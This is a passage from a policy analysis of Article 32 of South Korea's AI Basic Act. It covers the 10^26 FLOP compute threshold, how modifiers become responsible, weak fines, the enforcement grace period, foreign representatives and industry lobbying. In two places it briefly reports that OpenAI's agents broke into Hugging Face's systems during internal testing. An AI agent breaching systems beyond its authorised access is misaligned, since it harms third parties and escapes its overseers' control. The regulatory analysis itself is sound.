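Suppose a developer trains a model with 800 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. But the developer's hardware logs show 25,000 processors each sustaining 8 × 10^14 operations a second for 60 days, which comes to about 1.04 × 10^26, just over it. The figures can differ because when machines crash, engineers go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat some of the work. The logs include the lost work, which the formula leaves out. MSIT's Guidelines accept both methods.

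The Draft Notice counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" (further training that adapts a finished model), but allows developers to leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities. The developer in the example could reasonably exclude the work it lost in crashes, since that work contributed nothing to the final model.

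Other cases are harder. A developer might use an older model to write millions of practice problems for a new one. The compute used to write them should probably count, because this is arguably a form of data preparation and may improve the new model a great deal. A developer might also use 10^25 FLOP on a long experiment, abandon the resulting model, and apply what it learned to train the next one better. The wording could support either answer in this case, because the experiment improved the engineers' knowledge more than it improved any model.

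BSA objects that the Draft Notice does not define a substantial contribution. The objection is fair, and a short list of examples would resolve most of it. Without such a list, a developer slightly over the threshold has an obvious reason to decide that some of its training did not contribute substantially.

### When another company crosses the line

The Draft Notice also applies Article 32 to a company that brings someone else's AI into scope by making a "substantial modification" to it. For example, if one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is below the threshold and the company has no Article 32 duties for it. If a second company trains the model further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If the model also meets the conditions on technology and risk, the second company has to carry out every Article 32 duty, even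 though it did only a seventh of the computing.

Without a rule like this, a company could train a model to just below the threshold and hand it to a partner to finish, leaving nobody responsible for the result.

BSA's first objection is that fine-tuning is routine and businesses need to know when it will trigger the duties. This is less worrying than it sounds because routine fine-tuning adds little compute. If the base model has 500 billion active parameters, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company would have to do this more than three thousand times to get from 9 × 10^25 FLOP to the threshold. The second company in the example would have needed about five trillion tokens, far more than a business would routinely use to adapt a chatbot.

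The main difficulty is that the second company may not know how much compute was used to train the base model. If the base developer keeps that figure secret, nobody else can tell whether a large round of further training will take the total over the threshold. MSIT could require developers of models above, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP to give the figure to companies that plan to train those models further. BSA does not propose this, although the requirement would help the businesses BSA is worried about.

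BSA's other objection is stronger. Article 32 covers a system's whole life, including its original training, but modifying a model does not give a company access to the training data, design, test results or known weaknesses. The modifier would have to document all of this despite knowing the least about how the model was built, while the original developer would owe nothing. BSA wants to limit the modifier's duties to the risks its own modification creates.

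That would go too far the other way. The base model might already be able to find serious flaws in banking software, and the further training might make it only slightly better at this. The original developer would have no Article 32 duty to look for the danger because its model was below the threshold, and the modifier would have none because it did not create the danger. It would be better to make the modifier test the whole finished model, which it can do without seeing any training data, but excuse it from explaining decisions it did not make.

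MSIT has already divided duties in a similar way for high-impact AI. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 drafts would allow a company using a system to rely on measures the developer had taken, unless the company substantially changed what the system does.

"Substantial" is also ambiguous in a way that measuring extra computing does not resolve. The Korean version of BSA's comments uses two different words for it, one closer to "real" and the other to "considerable". A developer might spend 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model but filter out so much dangerous material that the model poses no broad and serious risk. Another company could then put some of that material back in a few days. This would be a real change even though it took very little computing, and it could bring the model into scope by making it meet the condition on risk.

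The rule seems to miss modifications that make an in-scope model less safe. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for anyone to download, and somebody strips out its safeguards. The modification did not bring the model into scope, because the model was already in scope. BSA argues that the original developer should not automatically answer for risks that later modifications create. That is reasonable, since the developer cannot control every copy, but then nobody would have to manage the new risk. BSA's proposal to make modifiers responsible for their own changes would work well here if MSIT extended the rule to models already in scope.

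### Models or systems?

BSA also wants MSIT to confirm that the duties apply to AI models rather than AI systems. A model is the underlying technology, and a system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. Hundreds of translation apps and chatbots might use the same language model. If Article 32 applied to systems, each app might arguably count as a separate high-performance system, even though its maker had not trained a model.

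The Draft Notice limits this problem by putting the duties on the developer of an in-scope AI and on anyone who brings an AI into scope by modifying it. The duties don't fall on a company that merely connects a model to its app. Still, the underlying rules are vague about who is responsible for what. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act has little detail on which companies in the supply chain each requirement covers. When the Decree was still a draft, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, complained that MSIT needed to define the responsibilities of developers and of the companies that deploy their systems more precisely (CCIA, 2025).

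BSA bases its argument for models on the compute condition, and it is right about that condition. Training compute is a property of a model and stays the same whether the model translates menus or runs a power station. But the risk condition also depends on what a model can access. The model behind the hospital's record-keeping agent could delete an allergy warning only because a software company had given it access to patient files, which it would not have had in a translation app.

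A rule about models alone might encourage a developer to test its model in a chat window and ignore what happens when customers connect it to email, payments or medical records. The duties should probably apply to the model, so that one company is clearly responsible, but that company should have to assess the kinds of system that people are likely to build with the model. BSA wants MSIT to postpone the Notice partly because BSA expects the Improvement Working Group to consider the question.

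### Foreign, unreleased and military AI

If the largest models are mostly American, Article 32 will matter little unless it applies to foreign companies. On paper it does, because Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, export advice from the US government's International Trade Administration, tells American companies to assess their compliance before they launch there, especially if they offer large-scale advanced AI.

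Some foreign companies must also appoint a local representative, which gives MSIT a contact in the country. Under the draft Decree of September 2025, this applied to companies with total sales above 1 trillion won, or AI service sales above 10 billion won, in the previous year. A company below these limits could still owe the Article 32 duties. For example, a small foreign laboratory might publish a very large model for free, and thousands of Korean firms might use it. The laboratory would clearly affect the Korean market, but it might have no sales and no local representative.

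The Act is harder to apply to models that a company keeps to itself. Shin & Kim translate its definition of an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides AI". A laboratory that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for its own research is certainly a developer, but it is much less certain that it owes Article 32 duties for the model it has not provided to anyone. OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so a model does not need to be on sale to cause an incident. If the same thing happened to a Korean company, the effect on people in South Korea would be a good argument for applying the Act, but it would be better for MSIT to settle the question beforehand.

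Article 4 also exempts AI that is solely for national defence or national security, within limits that the Enforcement Decree sets. Because of the word "solely", a general model that the army uses and the public can also buy should remain in scope. A model built only for the military would be exempt no matter how much computing it took or how dangerous it was, and any safety rules for it would have to come from outside the Act.

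### Does training compute still track the danger?

A threshold based on training compute makes most sense if developers make their models more capable mainly by training them for longer on more data. That has become less true, because developers now get large improvements from later rounds of training, such as rewarding a model for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. They also get better results by letting a finished model work for longer on each task.

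The Draft Notice handles later training fairly well, because it counts all training that makes a substantial contribution, but it does not count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes a hundred times as much, and may let the model solve problems that it would otherwise have failed. A user could also run a thousand copies of the model as a team. In either case, the total for Article 32 would still be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

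A smaller model can also be trained on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. This can give it some of the larger model's abilities with much less computing. If only the computing used to train the smaller model itself counts, that model could fall well below the threshold.

ITIF criticises the threshold from the opposite direction, arguing that compute thresholds, labelling rules and the designation of high-impact AI are more likely to add administrative work than to make companies accountable. This is a weak objection to a threshold as high as 10^26, which mainly spares nearly every company the paperwork. Any lack of accountability comes from what Article 32 requires of the few companies still covered. Lee reports a more useful criticism, that the Act should depend more on risk and performance.

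Performance would be a better guide to danger than compute, but it is harder to use as the only test. A company can tell months ahead whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but it would have to build and test the model to learn whether it met a performance threshold. It also might not try very hard to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. The obvious compromise is to apply Article 32 to models that either exceed a compute threshold or score above some level on tests of, for instance, hacking or biology. MSIT cannot get this result by interpreting the Decree generously, because a model must currently meet all of the Decree's conditions, so the conditions themselves would have to be rewritten.

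Lowering the threshold would be simpler. MSIT indicated in November 2025 that it might adjust the threshold as the technology and its risks change. BSA expects the Working Group to ask whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the 9 × 10^25 base model and the 1.2 × 10^25 reasoning model would both meet the compute condition, while K-EXAONE would still be well below it.

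## What happens to a developer that does not comply, and what does the grace period suspend?

If a developer ignored Article 32 altogether, MSIT would first have to investigate, then order the developer to comply, and could fine it only for ignoring that order. MSIT has promised not to take most of these steps until at least late January 2027.

### From a suspicion to a fine

Article 40 of the Act lets the minister open a fact-finding investigation into breaches of the duties on safety, transparency and high-impact AI. According to Shin & Kim, the minister can do this after learning of an actual or suspected breach, or after receiving a report or complaint.

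Suspicion is a low threshold, but someone has to give the ministry a reason to suspect a violation. Few people are likely to do so for Article 32, because there are no public submissions and no protection for whistleblowers.

If MSIT finds a breach, it can order the developer to suspend or correct the breach. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for start-ups, places this power in Article 40 too. If the developer ignores the order, Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won.

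For example, suppose that in January 2028 a developer concludes that its new model meets the three conditions. Its documents are due in April, but it sends MSIT nothing. In September a former employee tips off MSIT, which investigates and orders the developer to file within 30 days. If the developer files on the 29th day, it owes nothing, even though its documents are about six months late.

MSIT eventually gets its documents, which is presumably why orders come before fines. But a developer that expects an order before a fine has little financial reason to file before the ministry asks.

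Only a few breaches can lead to a fine without an order first. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL) lists the finable acts, and breaching Article 32 is not among them.

| Breach | Can MSIT fine it directly? |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a service uses AI | Yes |
| Not naming a domestic representative when required | Yes |
| Ignoring a suspension or corrective order | Yes |
| Failing to manage risk, handle incidents or submit results (Article 32) | No, only after an ignored order |
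| Failing to meet the duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | No, only after an ignored order |

The last row is based on *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a chapter by lawyers at Dentons Lee. On paper, an online shop that forgets to tell customers about its chatbot is therefore closer to a fine than a developer that never tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

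Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as a finable act, but this is probably a mistake. The first item in Article 43's list is failing to notify users. The second is failing to name a representative, according to the lawyer 이수경 (2026) in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, and the third is ignoring an order. These are the same three acts that BKL lists.

If Cooley is wrong, a developer could turn inspectors away without being fined for the refusal itself. MSIT could still show that the developer had not filed its results, because the ministry knows what it has received. Showing that a developer's risk assessment was careless would be much harder, because the evidence is inside the company.

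### How much would the fine matter?

The maximum of 30 million won is about $20,400, in the Reuters conversion that PYMNTS repeats. Training a frontier model can easily cost $100 million or more. Against $100 million, the fine comes to

20,400 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.02%.

If a developer spent that $100 million evenly over 100 days, the fine would equal about half an hour of training.

Complying would cost more than the maximum fine, because even one experienced engineer on the incident team that the Guidelines ask for would cost more than that in a year. A developer that cared only about the fine would therefore save money by ignoring both Article 32 and the order.

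Fines for repeated orders would still be small compared with the $100 million. If MSIT could issue a new order every month and the developer ignored all twelve in a year, the maximum fines would total 360 million won, or roughly $245,000. It would take about fifty maximum fines to reach 1% of the $100 million.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article by Min for IAPP, calls the sum of 30 million won "nominal". For a frontier developer, that is a fair description. The sum might matter to a small Korean start-up, but such a company is very unlikely to have trained a model using 10^26 FLOP.

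### Could an order hurt more than the fine?

An order to take a service offline could cost a large developer more in a day than fines under Article 43 could in a decade. Cooley says MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety. Other accounts of Article 40 describe a narrower power to suspend or correct a *violation*. A developer that had failed to file its results would correct the violation by filing them. MSIT would have a stronger, though still uncertain, case for taking a model offline if the developer had left a grave risk unmitigated.

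A company that kept its model running in defiance of a suspension order would also face only the same fine, of at most 30 million won, unless MSIT could use another law against it.

A US case from June 2026 shows how much more effect a stop order can have when a company cannot safely ignore it. Three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from that model and a more restricted version of it. Perez recounts that Anthropic disputed the reasons but could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not redeploy the public model worldwide until 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. The directive relied on national-security powers, which companies take much more seriously than a $20,400 fine.

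Loss of reputation might be a stronger incentive to comply. Banks and hospitals often ask their suppliers whether they comply with the law, and a developer would not want to tell them that it was defying a ministry. A Korean developer that wants to join a government-funded AI project has another reason to obey, because the ministry that issues the orders also promotes the industry. A foreign developer has less to lose in this way. This is partly guesswork, because MSIT does not seem to have issued an order under Article 32 that would show how companies react.

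In April 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported industry fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. An investigation would not cripple a frontier laboratory, but the laboratory might have to show officials its test results, internal messages and training records, and it would probably much prefer to pay the fine.

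Min expects the real pressure to come from privacy law, which has an established regulator. That law would help in some of the cases Article 32 is meant for. The privacy regulator would have an obvious reason to act if a model leaked a million people's medical histories, but not if a developer had failed to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, since no personal data would be involved.

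### What the grace period defers

Published accounts differ on whether MSIT has suspended only fines or investigations as well. Choi and colleagues and Cooley mention only fines, while Jie, reporting on a ministry briefing, includes investigations. The accounts seem to differ mainly because MSIT expanded what it promised to suspend over time.

| Date | MSIT's position |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | It may suspend fines for some time |
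| September 2025 | It will defer fines, for a period not yet decided |
| October 2025 | It is considering deferring investigations too |
| November 2025 | It will defer fines for at least one year |
| January 2026 | It will defer investigations and administrative sanctions for at least one year |

In June, the Ministry of Science and ICT reported to the new president's planning team that suspending the fines would have a similar effect to delaying the provision itself, according to *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, brought up investigations at a National Assembly hearing on 29 October, with the aim of easing the burden on start-ups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. Two weeks later, the ministry promised at least a year without fines in its press release *Draft Enforcement Decree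 of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, but left out investigations.

The January statement is the latest and most complete of these. Two days before the Act took effect, officials told reporters that MSIT would not conduct fact-finding investigations or impose administrative sanctions during the grace period, and would offer consultations and education instead. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) also lists corrective orders among the suspended measures, which makes sense because MSIT would normally need to investigate before issuing one.

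According to the International Trade Administration, investigations and fines are "generally" deferred, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Jie's account of the briefing does not mention this exception, but it is easy to believe, because a ministry would be under great pressure to investigate after a death.

If the patient in the hospital example died during the grace period, MSIT could investigate the model's developer. If the patient had a severe reaction but recovered, it is less clear that the exception would apply. The phrase "human-rights violations" is also vague. It might cover only something like mass surveillance, or it might extend to any serious leak of private data.

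These exceptions fit Article 32 badly because they depend on harm that has already happened, while most of what Article 32 requires is meant to prevent harm. A developer that skipped its risk assessment, set up no incident team and filed nothing would fall outside the exceptions as long as no harm had occurred.

Deferring investigations probably weakens Article 32 more than deferring fines does. The fines are too small to matter much to a frontier developer, but an investigation is MSIT's main way to check whether a developer's account of its own risks is accurate. Without investigations, MSIT can read what developers send and ask them questions, but it can't verify most of the answers.

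### A promise by the ministry

The grace period seems to be a ministry policy rather than a provision of the Act or the Enforcement Decree. Shin & Kim attribute it to an MSIT announcement, and officials have left open the possibility of extending it as international standards and market conditions develop. In September 2025, BKL called it a key feature of the draft Decree, but cited no article and expected the ministry to settle its length by consulting stakeholders.

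If the grace period is only a policy, MSIT can shorten, extend or narrow it without asking the National Assembly. It could also treat some duties differently from others, for instance by enforcing Article 32 from January 2027 while giving small companies longer to label AI-generated images. A company that MSIT fined without warning during the grace period could argue that it had relied on the ministry's promise, and it might well win, but it could not cite a clause that suspends the law.

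The promise also does not suspend the duties. Any developer whose system meets the three conditions has had to carry them out since 22 January 2026. Min quotes ministry documents in which the ministry sought an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium", which is roughly right for penalties but not for the duties.

This distinction has practical effects. Business customers may require a developer to promise that it complies with Korean law, and a developer that has ignored Article 32 could not honestly do so. Someone harmed by a model might also use the breach as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, though Korean courts have not yet shown how much weight they would give it.

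A developer cannot safely put off complying until the grace period ends. If it should have filed in June 2026 and still has not filed in February 2027, MSIT can then order it to file. MSIT would not need to punish anything the developer did in 2026, because the failure to file would be continuing. But a developer that makes its overdue filing in January 2027 will probably have lost nothing by waiting.

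### How does the ministry reach a foreign developer?

Article 36 requires some foreign companies with no address or business office in South Korea to name a domestic representative, so that officials with questions have someone to contact.

According to 이수경, Article 29 of the Enforcement Decree requires this of a company that meets any one of four conditions:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
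- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for ignoring an MSIT order.

Min argues that the thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. This is true of the first threshold, but quite a small company can pass the second, which is $6.6 million in AI sales. The exchange rate can also determine whether a company passes the second threshold. AI sales of $7 million come to 9.8 billion won at 1,400 won to the dollar, just under it, and 10.5 billion won at 1,500, just over it.

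A laboratory that earns nothing could still have to appoint a representative under the condition on user numbers, if enough people in South Korea use its own app. That condition might not cover a laboratory that publishes a model for Korean companies to run on their own computers, because it is unclear whether those companies' customers count as the laboratory's users. The fourth condition doesn't help much with such a laboratory, because MSIT would have to investigate it, issue it an order and fine it, all without a representative, before it could require one.

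This rule especially matters to developers under Article 32 because one of the representative's three tasks is to submit their results to the ministry. The other two concern high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the law in doing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's own. The representative can be a person or firm of any nationality with an address or office in South Korea, but needs to be able to communicate well in Korean. The company must give the ministry the representative's contact details and publish them online.

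Cooley describes the representative as also responsible for responding to government inquiries. 이수경's list is narrower and includes neither inquiries nor reports of individual incidents. If MSIT finalises the requirement to report incidents within 24 hours, it should state whether the representative can or must send the report. Otherwise, a developer in San Francisco might lose several of those hours working out who in Seoul should notify the ministry.

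A company that fails to name a required representative can face a fine of 20 million won, or roughly $13,600. The fine is the same for a first and a third violation, whereas Korean fines usually rise with repeat violations.

### Who has named a representative?

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the duty took effect, only Anthropic had both named a representative and reported the appointment to MSIT, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (이나연, 2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork. OpenAI had not completed its report.

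Part of the difficulty may be that the rule covers companies with "no address or business office" in the country. Google and OpenAI both have Korean subsidiaries, so they could argue that it does not apply to them. A ministry official told 이나연 that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, and that a company whose overseas headquarters runs it may need a representative despite having a subsidiary. This interpretation serves the rule's purpose, but it is not the most natural reading of the wording, and a company could challenge it.

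People in the industry gave 이나연 two other explanations. The large companies had been talking to MSIT about the Act since before it took effect, so they did not see the formality as urgent. Some may also have been waiting to see whether the rules would change. In May 2026, Cho In-chul of the Democratic Party and other members had introduced a bill that would require foreign companies to give preference to their own Korean subsidiaries as representatives, report any change and keep a permanent line of contact. The National Information Society Agency, a public agency, had also commissioned a study on how the system should work.

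The duty is modest, but breaching it is one of the few violations of the Act that can lead directly to a fine. Only one of these three leading developers had finished the process by August, which suggests that a small, deferred fine does not make companies hurry. The delays do not show that they would neglect Article 32, since a developer could be slow to file a form and still take testing for dangerous abilities seriously. MSIT responded by planning to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to ask about the delays and urge them to file.

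A developer's choice of representative may matter as much as whether it appoints one. When South Korea's privacy regulator checked a similar scheme under its own law, it found that sixteen foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named a law firm or a separate company although they had Korean subsidiaries. It advised them to switch to the subsidiaries. A law firm can pass documents to the ministry, but it is less likely than a subsidiary to know why a model went wrong.

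### The record so far, and what happens in January 2027

MSIT does not seem to have announced any investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act, or any submission under Article 32. This is weak evidence about whether developers comply, because the ministry has promised not to issue most orders, submissions are not public, and in January 2026 the government believed no model was in scope.

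Inquiries to MSIT's support desk give some idea of what worries companies. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조벼리, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counts as high-impact AI. The remaining 132 covered everything else, including Article 32. The low priority is unsurprising, because thousands of Korean companies use generative AI and very few could train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The developers that might be in scope also have their own channels to the ministry.

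The grace period's one-year minimum ends in late January 2027. As of early December 2026, MSIT does not seem to have announced whether it will extend the period. The clearest statement is still the one from January 2026, which said that it might.

An extension of the grace period looks more likely than not, at least for some of the duties. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문. It would be awkward to start fining companies months before they receive the new guidelines, or in the same month. MSIT does not seem to have finalised the Notice on Article 32 either. Companies also like the current approach. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that, at an event in October 2026, Amazon Web Services praised South Korea's first year, with its emphasis on guidance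 over punishment, as a model for other countries.

But the case for an extension is much weaker for Article 32 than for the rest of the Act. Bae justified deferring investigations by citing the burden on start-ups, and the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a asked for three years of relief for ventures and start-ups. A developer that can pay for 10^26 FLOP of training does not need that kind of relief. The best argument for waiting is that the Notice is unfinished, but the ministry can finish it itself. It could then resume investigations under Article 32 and leave the grace period in place for everyone else.

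## How were the detailed rules written, and who pressed to change them?

MSIT can finish the Notice on Article 32 by itself, but the text has been in draft since September 2025. By then, companies, trade groups and lawmakers were trying to soften or postpone the Act, mostly because of its rules on labelling and high-impact AI. The pressure on Article 32 came mainly from American organisations. They got more time and one useful change to the Enforcement Decree, but did not get the compute threshold removed.

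### The drafts, step by step

MSIT had planned to publish a draft Decree by the end of June 2025. It released a first version, with 34 provisions, on 8 September, according to Lee's paper for the Stimson Center. More than 80 outside experts had worked on the rules in a task force, and the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

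| Date | Step | Effect on Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | First draft Decree | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
| 17 September 2025 | Two draft Notices, five draft Guidelines | First account of how to manage risk and report incidents |
| 12 November 2025 | Updated draft Decree, open for comment until 22 December | Threshold unchanged |
| 21–22 January 2026 | Final Decree and Guidelines | All three conditions in the Decree, methods still only advice |
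| Late March 2026 | Improvement Working Group begins | The Act itself open to revision |
| July 2026 | Formal Draft Notice, with industry comments in August | Methods would become binding |

In its press release of 12 November, the Ministry of Science and ICT invited comments on the draft Notices and Guidelines until 21 January 2026. It published the final Guidelines on 22 January. Officials could read comments as they arrived, but those sent in the last week can't have had much influence.

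Most of the concessions in the November draft concerned high-impact AI. For example, similar measures taken under another law would count as compliance. The ministry's summary lists no such relief for Article 32.

Two changes elsewhere in the Decree do affect frontier developers. The November draft let officials decline to investigate if they already had enough evidence, or if a complaint had an improper purpose. The first exception makes sense. The second is riskier, because a former employee who reports a developer may well have a grudge even if the report is accurate.

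The other change concerns when foreign companies need a domestic representative. Under the November draft, a company needed one, regardless of its sales, if MSIT had asked it for data about an incident involving its AI service. That would have given officials a contact soon after an accident at a small foreign laboratory. The final Decree replaces this condition with the one about a past fine, which will probably almost never apply.

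### Why 10^26?

In November, MSIT justified its threshold by pointing to foreign rules and the progress of the technology. It cited a US standard of 10^26, and a note compared California's 10^26 with the EU's 10^25. The ministry therefore knew that the EU's threshold was ten times lower when it chose 10^26.

The American precedent was weaker than this suggests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, which uses the same number, on 29 September 2025, three weeks after MSIT had proposed the 10^26 threshold. In early September the ministry was following either a revoked federal order or an unsigned state bill, though by November it could cite a signed law.

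Using another government's number is practical because developers already track it, and a Korean ministry that had never tested a frontier model would have struggled to justify its own. But MSIT's explanation does not connect 10^26 with any level of danger. Biden's order set the figure above the estimated compute of every model then on the market, to catch the next generation. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right, models had begun to pass that threshold by September 2025.

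MSIT said at the time that no model had reached 10^26, so it probably meant the threshold for future models. The choice fits its promise of minimum regulation better than it fits any safety argument the ministry has published.

### How two more conditions reached the Decree

MSIT's plan included the conditions on advanced technology and serious risk from the start. The Asia Business Daily mentioned both in its report on the September draft, but the Decree itself did not yet contain them.

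CCIA, an American technology trade group, reproduced draft Article 23 in its comments. The draft covered systems that reached the compute threshold and met standards the minister would announce later, taking account of technical progress and risk. The three-part test was in the non-binding Guidelines. CCIA asked MSIT to move the test into the Decree, and the final Decree contains all three conditions.

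This improved legal certainty. Under the September design, the minister could have changed who owed the Article 32 duties just by rewriting a Notice. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a training run can reasonably expect more stable rules.

This makes the rules less flexible than under the September design. Suppose MSIT concludes that the condition on advanced technology excludes older models that are still dangerous. Under the September design, the minister might have fixed this with a new Notice. Now the government has to amend the Decree, which is slower but feasible. MSIT published its last amendment for comment on 21 May 2026, and Shin & Kim give 21 July as the date it would take effect.

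It is less clear that MSIT made the change because CCIA asked. The change closely matches CCIA's request, but Korean lawyers often argue that the conditions for a legal duty belong in binding law. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, made the same argument about high-impact AI in 조벼리's article on gaps in the Act. The government's own legal reviewers could easily have raised it as well.

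### Why is the Notice still a draft?

MSIT formally proposed the Notice on high-impact AI in March 2026 and the Notice on Article 32 in July, but had finalised neither by 29 October. It does not seem to have given a reason. The best clue is *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박동해, 2026), a report on demands from the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents the country's large companies.

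The ministry finished neither the detailed rules for Article 32 nor the Notice on high-impact AI. It took up the Notice first, which is understandable because that Notice affects many more Korean companies.

A lack of urgency probably explains much of the delay. MSIT believed in January that no model was in scope, it had deferred fines and investigations, and its Guidelines already gave developers a rough idea of what to do.

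The ministry can move faster when it has a deadline. In the summer of 2026, it took two months to complete an amendment to the Decree covering support for industry and access to AI for disadvantaged groups. The National Assembly had already fixed the date on which that part of the Act would take effect, so the ministry had to have the details ready. The Notice on Article 32 had no such deadline, so its slower progress doesn't necessarily mean that MSIT puts promoting AI ahead of safety.

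The Working Group is a weaker explanation. MSIT set it up in March to review the Act but still proposed the Draft Notice in July, so the ministry evidently did not think it had to wait for the review to finish.

### The attempts to postpone the Act

The campaign against the Act's duties began soon after the law passed. In March 2025, 65 experts formed a committee to study amendments to the Act's scope, obligations and sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Companies were complaining that a law meant to promote AI was really a regulatory one.

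Some lawmakers wanted to delay the duties. Lee reports that at least one proposed putting them off until January 2029, three years after the Act was due to take effect. Lee does not name the lawmaker, but Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party also sought three years of relief.

The proposal to postpone the duties failed in practice, since they took effect on schedule in January 2026. The Assembly could easily have changed the date when it amended other parts of the Act on 30 December 2025, but did not. A postponement bill may still be in committee, but passing it would achieve little now that the start date has passed. Lawmakers who still want relief would have to suspend duties already in force.

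Lee presents the grace period as the government's response to these demands and to the delays in the EU's AI law. It was a compromise between the government, which wanted the Act to start on time, and companies that wanted it delayed. It gave start-ups worried about being fined for a missing label most of what they had asked for.

The argument then moved from postponing the Act to amending it. Ten days before it took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for a public debate on amendments while the Act was being enforced.

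### What American groups asked for and got

CCIA made the most detailed case against the compute threshold during the drafting. It objected mainly to which companies would have to meet the safety duties. It called the duties themselves "not onerous, and in line with voluntary practices adopted by industry".

CCIA used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, as its example. The model was comparable, it argued, to systems South Korea would treat as high-risk, but would escape because it had used so little compute. DeepSeek's published figures are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives

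6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The example does show that an efficient developer can do a great deal with little compute. But it is less damaging than it looks, because the American models DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched at the time, such as GPT-4o, were probably below 10^26 as well. Article 32 would have missed all of them equally.

CCIA then argued that if the threshold mostly covers American companies but not Korean or Chinese ones, it could conflict with South Korea's commitments under the World Trade Organization and its free trade agreement with the United States. This argument is weak, because a Korean laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP has the same duties as an American one. A trade lawyer could still argue that a neutral rule discriminates in practice, but CCIA's preferred alternative, a test of capabilities,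 would also cover mostly American companies for as long as they make the most capable models. CCIA had also just described the duties as not onerous, which makes it hard to show that they cause serious harm.

The American government does not seem to have objected publicly to the Article 32 threshold. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the two countries promised that American companies would not face discrimination under laws on digital services, and gave network usage fees and online platform rules as examples. Korean officials may well have considered American reactions when they chose a threshold that came from the United States, but there is no good public evidence that trade talks changed Article 32.

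ITIF, a Washington think tank, wanted the Assembly to remove the compute threshold from Article 32. It proposed that the Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI) instead test AI systems after release in fields such as health care and finance, track failures and publish its findings. ITIF reasoned that a model that behaves well in a laboratory can still behave badly in a hospital. It also pointed out that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models could miss a powerful vision model.

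ITIF's plan is partly a good idea because it would require outside tests and published results, and Article 32 requires neither. But testing only after release would come too late for some of the worst risks. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and the institute then finds that it can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. Harm can also occur before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. It would be better to add the institute's tests to the developer's duties than to replace those duties.

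BSA, the software trade group, filed its comments on the November draft on 22 December 2025, the last day for comments. It asked MSIT to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which include the frontier duties. Its more specific requests were about transparency, high-impact AI and enforcement. For example, BSA wanted MSIT to investigate only where there were reasonable grounds to believe a violation had happened, and to get a court's permission before inspecting a company's premises.

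That last request would have mattered for Article 32. Since the submissions are secret, MSIT will often have little more than a suspicion before it investigates a company. Requiring stronger grounds would make it hard to catch a developer that had filed a falsely reassuring risk assessment. Requiring a court's permission for on-site visits is a more reasonable safeguard, if a judge can give it quickly. Both changes would probably require amending Article 40 of the Act, which MSIT cannot do by decree.

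The table sets the main demands on Article 32 beside the results so far.

| Who asked | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Replace the compute threshold with an assessment of capabilities | Refused |
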